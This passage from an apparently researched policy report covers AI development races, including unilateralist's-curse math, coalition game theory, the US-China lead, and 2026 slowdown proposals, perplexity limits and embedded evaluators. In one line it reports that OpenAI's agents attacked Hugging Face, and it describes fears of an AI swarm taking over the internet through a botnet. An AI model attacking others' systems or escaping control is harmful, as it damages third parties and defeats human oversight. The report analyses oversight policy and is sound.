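If p is 0.1, the chance rises quickly with the number of actors:

| Actors able to take the step | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
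| 20 | 88% |

For ten actors together to be as safe as one, each would have to misjudge the step only about 1% of the time.

One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The case of GPT-2 was similar but harmless. OpenAI was holding the model back, but that effectively ended when two graduates published their copy.

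Real developers differ in how willing they are to release a model, and the most willing one adds the most risk. If nine developers each have a 2% chance of releasing something harmful and the tenth has an 80% chance, the average is about 10%, but the chance that at least one releases it is 83%, compared with 65% if all ten had a 10% chance. A company whose business depends on publishing weights could be that tenth developer. But AI companies read the same research and hire from each other, so their errors are probably not independent. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the risk grows more slowly with the number of developers than the formula suggests.

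### How actors can avoid the curse

Actors can share their evidence before deciding, although sharing it is sometimes dangerous in itself. They can also agree to follow a majority vote. If five actors each have a 10% chance of being wrong, voting reduces the chance of a mistaken release from 41% to about 1%, because at least three would have to be wrong at once.

Holding a vote means deciding who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot take a step only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. Leaving them out tilts the vote towards optimists. In AI, a vote among frontier companies would exclude every researcher who decided not to build frontier systems because of the danger.

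An actor who cannot communicate with the others can still allow for the curse by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, where the step is equally likely to be good or bad, an actor should go ahead only if the step looks good by a margin of about half the typical error in an estimate when there are two actors, and a full typical error when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a problem for all actors, when those who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. This is a fair correction to the theory, but it is less reassuring about companies, because they profit from a release and so have a reason to trust a favourable estimate.

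The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everybody to join, because a single mistaken refusal can spoil it. Ten developers who each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement would fail to reach it 65% of the time. Joliot's refusal in 1939 spoiled the plan to keep fission results secret.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the group can prevent beneficial actions. Many advances came from people who ignored their colleagues' objections, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, if he had followed the views of others with access to them. People may remember these cases because they turned out well, but they are still a reason to reserve strict deference for irreversible steps.

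### When each contribution helps a little

Some kinds of restraint work even if one developer refuses. A company that publishes safety research or reports its accidents helps the others even if none of them does the same. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies agreements between countries on problems of this type, such as protecting the climate. No authority can force a country to sign, so an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that joining and staying are in each country's own interest.

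In an example with ten actors, each can give up 2.5 units of value to provide 1 unit to every actor, including itself. An actor who contributes alone loses 1.5 units overall. If all ten contribute, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 units.

Barrett assumes that the members of an agreement decide jointly, and contribute only if they would be better off than if none of them contributed. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by contributing, so they do nothing. Three would each get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they contribute. The table shows what happens if one member then considers leaving.

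| Members | A member that stays gets | A member that leaves gets | Does anyone gain by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the other two stop | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3, because the other three carry on | Yes |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9, because the other nine carry on | Yes |

A coalition of three is therefore stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. An outsider already gets 3 from the members' contributions and would get only 1.5 as a fourth member. In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a contribution divided by its benefit to each actor, which is 2.5/1 here.

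The three members and seven outsiders gain a total of 22.5 out of a possible 75. Barrett also finds that more actors cooperate when there is less to gain from cooperation. If each contribution cost 7.5, eight actors would cooperate, but even full cooperation would be worth only 25. Members stay when their leaving would make the others stop contributing, which happens in a large group only if contributing is barely worthwhile.

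All ten could threaten to stop contributing if anyone left, and nobody would leave if everyone believed the threat. But carrying it out would lose each of the remaining nine 6.5, so they would be tempted to forgive whoever left and keep contributing. Barrett shows that this limits cooperation to three actors in the example, even when they meet repeatedly. In his model, two actors who both gain from cooperating can always sustain it, which is one reason to be careful about applying results for two AI companies to a larger field.

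Better monitoring does not solve this problem. In one version of the model, every country that signs keeps its word, and the stable number of signatories is still three. Embedded evaluators could show whether the members of a slowdown agreement were complying, but they would not give anyone else a reason to join.

The limit of three comes from particular assumptions. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) reports that a common type of climate model also gives coalitions of at most three countries, but finds that a coalition can grow if its members choose how long the agreement lasts. While the coalition is small, they may offer only a short agreement, hoping for more members later. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, which hurts everyone and makes staying outside less attractive. In *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, Karp and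 Simon (2012) note that the consensus that coalitions stay small depends on specific numerical forms.

Barrett's actors are also identical, whereas AI developers differ greatly in size. He warns against applying the results carelessly to companies. Where the law allows companies to cooperate, they can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing.

### When others follow

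In Barrett's example, an actor gives up the same amount by joining no matter how many others have joined. But some practices become more attractive as more actors adopt them. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) began with the example of airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In that example, an airline gains more from its own precautions if other airlines take them too.

Suppose that each of ten actors gets 4 from an old practice, while a new practice gives each user 1 for every other actor that uses it. Nobody gains by switching alone, but if everybody switches, each gets 9 and nobody wants to go back. If five actors switch together, the other five gain by switching too, because each would get 5 from the new practice and only 4 from the old. Heal and Kunreuther call a group like the first five a tipping set. If the old practice were worth only 0.5, one actor would be enough.

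A single actor can also be decisive when the actors value the old practice differently. In another of their examples, the old practice is worth 0.91 to the first actor, 1.82 to the second, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. If the tenth actor switches, the first gains by following, because 1 is more than 0.91. The second then gains too, because 2 is more than 1.82, and so on until all ten have switched. No other actor can get all ten to switch this way, because the tenth would get only 9 by following the other nine. The tenth can also reverse the process by switching back.

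The decisive actor in this example likes the old practice best and ends up 0.1 worse off after the change, so a small payment from the others would persuade it. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, suggest payments or regulation for this purpose. They prove that, if each actor's switch affects all the others equally, the smallest tipping set consists of the actors with the largest effect. A regulator would then need to persuade or compel only those few.

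Safety practices at AI companies could tip in this way. For instance, once most large customers expect outside evaluation, a company without it loses sales. A pause is less likely to tip, because each company that stops leaves more customers for those that continue. A pause could still tip if companies fear a disaster enough that each would slow down if the others did, as in the middle region of the two-company model.

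### Well-connected developers

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates 100 to about 1,000 developers, each racing against its neighbours in a network. Each developer either always takes precautions or never does. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. Developers that skip them move 1.5 times as fast in most of the simulations, but may lose everything in a disaster. From time to time, a developer compares its results with a neighbour's and tends to copy the neighbour's approach if the neighbour did better.

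In a short race for a large prize, everyone does better if everyone is careful, as long as careless development has more than a 33% chance of causing disaster. But when every developer races every other, carelessness still tends to spread if that chance is below 78%. Arranging developers in a grid, where each has four neighbours, makes almost no difference.

Carelessness becomes less common when a few developers have many links and most have few. In short races, the best-connected developers tend to be careful, and if they are made permanently careful, many others become careful too. In long races, where success depends more on steady sales than on the final prize, one careful developer in the best-connected position is usually enough to make the entire population careful. When the risk is low, however, precautions can hold back useful innovation.

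Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review related models of people and machines in which a small, stubbornly cooperative minority is enough to sustain cooperation. They add that how well this works depends on details such as how strongly individuals favour successful behaviour when imitating others.

These findings offer limited hope for the AI frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete directly, so they resemble the network where every developer races every other more than the one with a few hubs. The simulated advantage of hubs also largely disappears if developers' results are divided by their number of links, as they might be if competing in many markets is expensive. The hub result may apply better to smaller developers that copy the leaders' methods. The simulated developers also consider only who has done well so far,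 while real companies try to anticipate what a rival will do if they slow down.

### The count in December 2026

A group that holds back, like a single developer, can delay a capability only until the best developer outside it catches up:

| Who holds back | Who ends the delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | The second company | Weeks to a few months |
| The top two | The third company | Usually a few months at most |
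| All US developers ahead of China | The best Chinese developer | About six to nine months |
| Those and the leading Chinese developers | Another Chinese company or a newcomer | Nobody has measured it |

These are the longest possible delays if outsiders carry on as before. Each new member adds only its lead over the next outsider. If the second company is two weeks ahead of the third, persuading it to join adds two weeks. Persuading the last American company to join could add several months.

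An American slowdown would need to include more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia among the other American companies that build their own models. Meta is also ahead of its Chinese competitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If only the top three held back, an American rival could end the delay before any Chinese company did.

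The figure of six to nine months is uncertain. It starts from Epoch AI's average of seven months and ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models, but other estimates differ:

- The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
- Mozilla estimated three to six months in September 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could since have grown to as much as nine, because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation.
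- Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3% in October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The figure compares scores on one benchmark, 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's.

A gap in scores is a poor measure of how far behind a developer is in time unless we know how fast scores are rising, and the size of the gap varies with the test. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

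American companies could also spread the delay over a longer period. If they worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, a seven-month gap would take 14 months to close. This would still delay progress by seven months compared with working at full speed, but safety researchers would have 14 months to study gradually improving models. The gap might close more slowly, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to distil.

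Whether an American coalition is large enough depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei proposes starting with commitments by individual companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He accepts, in a passage Qian quotes, that the second step can gain no more time than the lead over China. That lead is shorter than the extra year or two he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

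Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

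A modest slowdown needs fewer members. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants in law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Both delays are probably shorter than American companies' present lead. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay alone postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are midpoints of wide ranges.

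Adding the leading Chinese developers would raise the limit, but it is hard to know which ones to include. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, and new ones appear without much warning. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. An agreement signed in May with the best-known Chinese developers would probably have left Meituan out. An agreement with the Chinese government could cover companies that have not yet started competing.

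### Payments and penalties

Members can change the number of cooperators by changing what outsiders gain from staying out. In the example with ten actors, an outsider loses 1.5 by joining the three members, but its contribution is worth a total of 3 to them. If each member paid the outsider 0.6, the outsider would gain 0.3 by joining and each original member would gain 0.4.

But once payments have brought in a fourth member, each of the original three has a new incentive to leave, because it would still benefit from the others' contributions. Payments therefore enlarge the coalition only if the original members have bound themselves to stay, for instance through a law that covers all American developers.

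A penalty on outsiders has the opposite effect. If each outsider lost slightly more than 1.5, each would prefer to join, and all ten could cooperate stably. Barrett credits the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions with this effect and notes that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no comparable penalty. He also thinks the ozone problem was unusually favourable to cooperation, because the benefits of a ban were so large that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted.

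Members must be willing to impose a penalty even when it also hurts them. For example, governments could bar an outsider's AI products from their markets, but their own businesses would then lose access to cheap models. Enforcement would also be harder than it was for CFCs, because customs officers can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model the way they can stop a refrigerator at the border.

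### Control of chips

Limiting outsiders' access to chips can let a group of developers delay for longer without needing the outsiders to agree. If export controls reduced Chinese developers' speed by a third, closing the present gap would take them ten and a half months instead of seven, so American companies could delay for three and a half months longer.

Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting their access to these chips and tools. Qian, who is sceptical of many American fears about China, agrees that the supply of advanced chips and memory is China's main constraint. China generates far more electricity than the United States, but cannot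 turn it into computing power without enough chips.

Recent evidence on chip controls is mixed. After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in other Asian countries, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed some releases. But Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Controls may therefore slow Chinese developers now while encouraging China to build a chip industry that the controls cannot restrict.

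The United States could also offer to relax its chip controls if Chinese developers joined a slowdown that both sides could verify. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the controls, which would protect the American lead but give up one of the most valuable things the United States could offer. The risk of offering chips is that China could later leave the agreement and keep those it had already received.

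### Cheaper training

All these counts apply to a particular moment. If training costs fall fourfold each year, as Kembery estimates, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $60 million in two years and $1 million in five. The number of companies at the frontier could stay small because the leaders keep spending more on better models, but the number able to build today's most capable model would keep growing.

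Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, writes that large organisations make most of the progress, but smaller teams soon reproduce it with far fewer resources. If this continues, and unsafe AI is much easier to build than safe AI, a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous systems before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal suggests better security and more secrecy, but a secretive company may struggle to hire researchers, who often prefer to work where they can publish.

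Voluntary restraint would quickly become less effective as more organisations became able to build a dangerous model, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each organisation had only a 1% chance of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5% with five organisations, 40% with 50 and more than 99% with 500. A small coalition can hold back a capability for a while, but defences must be ready by the time many others can afford to build it.

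## What stands in the way of a joint slowdown?

The leading American companies could gain several months by slowing down together, and in 2026 they began to discuss this in public. By December several of their heads had endorsed slower development, but they had not agreed on a limit, how to measure it or who would enforce it.

### From the July statement to the White House

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about automated AI research. They warned that capability might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control AI systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment.

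The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Critics accused them of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, of showing off their virtue and of being naive about China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) finds merit in these criticisms, and in the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop on its own. Leo Gao, a signatory from OpenAI, had given the usual answer to that complaint in a comment on the statement, saying that nobody is willing to stop alone.

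Amodei went further on 12 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps: every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

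The steps do not have to happen strictly in that order, and Anthropic committed only to the first. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, soon expressed support. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, disagreed.

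Neither of the two most important governments welcomed the idea. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and exclude the country from global AI governance.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of oversight:

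- controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

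### How fast was Anthropic moving?

On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range is wider because the index may not capture real capability well.

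METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the extra speed to AI's help with research, though it is very unsure of the exact share. People still led the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is different from a whole company's speed. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, making the other half 12 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.85 times as fast.

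The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may improve unusually fast on those tasks. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

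The finding shows how much a company would have to change just to return to its earlier pace. It does not show that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because most of the acceleration came before Amodei called for slower progress, and METR's data end less than seven weeks after that call, in late October.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

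- Risk assessments. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- Tests and audits. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
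- A speed limit. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Pacing. Regulators could block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability if safety had not improved to match.

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argue that even an AI that perfectly shared human values could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in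 a way that gives up human control, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | A regulator, under a law | The companies, by agreement |
| How to measure capability | Thresholds chosen by a qualified agency | Perplexity, combined with other tests |
| Where the first limit lies | Not stated | Not stated |
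| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| What happens after a breach | The regulator can block training, internal use or release | Not stated |

Amodei's waiting period might affect Anthropic and OpenAI differently. OpenAI attributes its acceleration in pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. If METR is right about Anthropic and OpenAI is right about itself, delaying AI's help with research would slow Anthropic more.

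### Measuring capability

Companies cannot keep to a shared limit unless they can tell when they have reached it. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The model sees a passage it has not trained on and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

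log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* come from a test on the company's own code. A lower score means better predictions. The middle column below shows each score as the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with this score |
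|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New capabilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they reach a specific safety milestone. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's monitors, which look for misbehaviour in models' written reasoning. He thinks AI might produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

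Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity also accounts for better training methods. Its main weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress in those nearly three years came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed almost all of that progress.

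Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,000 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their scores are 1.0 and 0.8. That difference is about as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to its first models that scored near 0.8.

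Microsoft avoided this problem by running one of its models on OpenAI's test with the same system of tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies could divide by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. They would also need a shared test, since few companies will get access to OpenAI's private code.

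Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. He also notes that no model can reach a score of zero, because some text is unpredictable. Near the unknown minimum, a small improvement could represent a large gain in intelligence. If a limit were in force, a company would have reason to make its models look worse on the test, for instance by training them on less code.

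Amodei welcomes OpenAI's figures as a step towards a common measure but prefers thresholds based on what models can do. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not named a specific test, and he wants it to publish its own perplexity scores. He recognises that securities law may make publishing them difficult until at least 14 December, because Anthropic has only just sold shares to the public.

Even a threshold based on capability can be hard to apply. Anthropic's scaling policy has special rules for models that help double the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central estimate is close to a doubling, but its range extends well above and below that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November that the company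 would publish its own analysis.

### Checking from inside

A company that slows down cannot tell from public releases whether its rivals have done the same, and Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how hidden capability can undermine an agreement. Amodei's remedy is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

METR's work at Anthropic shows why inside access matters. METR examined three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Mowshowitz notes that an observer who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The unreleased models showed that this argument was wrong. METR also compared its data with Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating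 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR had disagreed with the company before. In a May review that drew on private material, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that automated research by its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Evaluators with this kind of access are evidently willing to contradict the company that grants it.

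Evaluators such as METR would need to work faster to police a slowdown. METR's study took 11 weeks. At twice its old pace, Anthropic could make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about five months. A narrower check of training dates and model use could be quicker, and it would avoid much of the conflict over secrecy that led Anthropic to remove most of METR's best evidence. An evaluator inside one company cannot see what another company is doing, so every company in the agreement would have to let one in.

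Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its account of the dispute, reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

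The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets, including details that would help others build dangerous systems. But the effect on other employees may be similar either way. If they are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, saying less is safest for their careers. OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and three other organisations five weeks later. Clear written rules about what employees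 can tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who speak.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, because customers usually lose when rivals stop competing. A concern for safety does not necessarily excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

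Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said a few days later that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start giving the public confidence, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The two statements are compatible because a company can adopt Altman's examples, independent auditors and safety cases (structured arguments that a planned training run is safe enough), on its own. The legal risk is greater if rivals jointly decide how capable their next models may be or when to release them to customers.

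That makes antitrust law a larger problem for Altman and Brockman's plan than for Amodei's. Their plan depends on companies agreeing to a limit and gives governments no specific role. Under Amodei's plan, a regulator would impose the limit on each company separately, so the companies would not need an agreement. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption for safety agreements. The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards, but as a voluntary document it cannot exempt them from antitrust law.

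An antitrust exemption would need limits, because companies allowed to meet to discuss when to release models could also use the meetings to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer. A public agency could reduce this danger by attending the meetings and deciding whether to approve any agreement.

### China

The American and Chinese objections to a slowdown are hard to satisfy together. Trump fears that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, while the Global Times suspects that Americans want to slow China. Amodei's answer to Trump's fear adds to the Chinese suspicion, because he would keep the chip controls and also limit China's remote use of foreign data centres. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills for this purpose.

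The two governments have made a modest start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline can help contain an accident but does not limit what either country develops.

A binding agreement would need limits that each country could verify the other was following. Researchers have drafted one in which the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. But Anthropic sped up for reasons other than faster growth in computing power, so limits on computing power alone would miss an important cause of acceleration. The draft therefore also restricts dangerous research, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than chips.

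There is also disagreement about whether international coordination or domestic regulation should come first. *AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better in practice. Domestic rules would not need China's consent, and they would give American officials experience with measuring and enforcing a limit before negotiating one with China.

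### Too protective of incumbents, or too weak?

Some critics think a slowdown would mainly protect the companies proposing it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that large developers can afford the lawyers that regulation requires, so they could write the rules and keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker reports that he also says Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

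The first part of this criticism fits some of the proposals better than others. Expensive tests and security requirements would burden a new frontier company more than an established one. A limit on capability would stop the leaders first and let others catch up. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws, and keep developers liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for the last two. Still, Anthropic would have far more influence over the details of such a law than future competitors would.

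In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and gave little explanation, which lends some support to Le Pogam's worry about officials. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures before they block a model. Such procedures make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge, but they could also delay action against a model that is already causing harm.

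Other critics think the proposals would do far too little. The AI Futures Project wants to minimise the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes. Lifland, one of its researchers, expects reducing the risk that far to take many years, but Amodei's waiting period would gain only months.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar's reason: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Altman and Brockman accept much of that reasoning, since they say they would rather not build superintelligence at all than lose control of it. Unlike Casar, they expect better safeguards and more capable people to make higher limits acceptable over time.

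The disagreement depends largely on how much time safety research needs. If the main problems are poor security and careless training, as Amodei's proposals suggest, a delay of a year or two could make a large difference. If nobody knows how to control a system much more intelligent than people, a short delay mostly postpones the danger. In that case, a rule that lets capability rise after each safety test is only as reliable as the test. Pachocki himself expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well as models improve.

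### What the companies have actually changed

Companies have changed some of their behaviour. Anthropic has postponed pretraining by six weeks, given METR access to its offices and systems, and moved staff to safety and security. OpenAI has interrupted training, and Brockman says it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects while engineers worked on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September, OpenAI also abandoned the release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra after the new model did worse on safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The model was apparently GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI says it held back.

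OpenAI has also made a real change by publishing its perplexity scores, which help competitors judge its progress. Microsoft has already published a score of its own. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date for agreeing on one.

The joint part of the slowdown is only a proposal. No company has promised to stop at a particular level of capability if its rivals do, and Amodei's five principles are not law. Diario TI reports that he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. In a passage of its share prospectus that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", although it disclosed the training delay in the same document.

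Companies have also kept releasing advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This is consistent with their promises, since Amodei and Altman both say pacing does not mean stopping. Google has announced no delay comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and it has kept releasing new Gemini models since.

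## How does the way a developer earns money affect its safety choices?

No law or agreement limits how fast companies may develop AI, so each company decides how much to spend on safety and how long to wait. Customers, courts and regulators can make caution profitable, but they do this much better for some harms than for others.

### When safety pays

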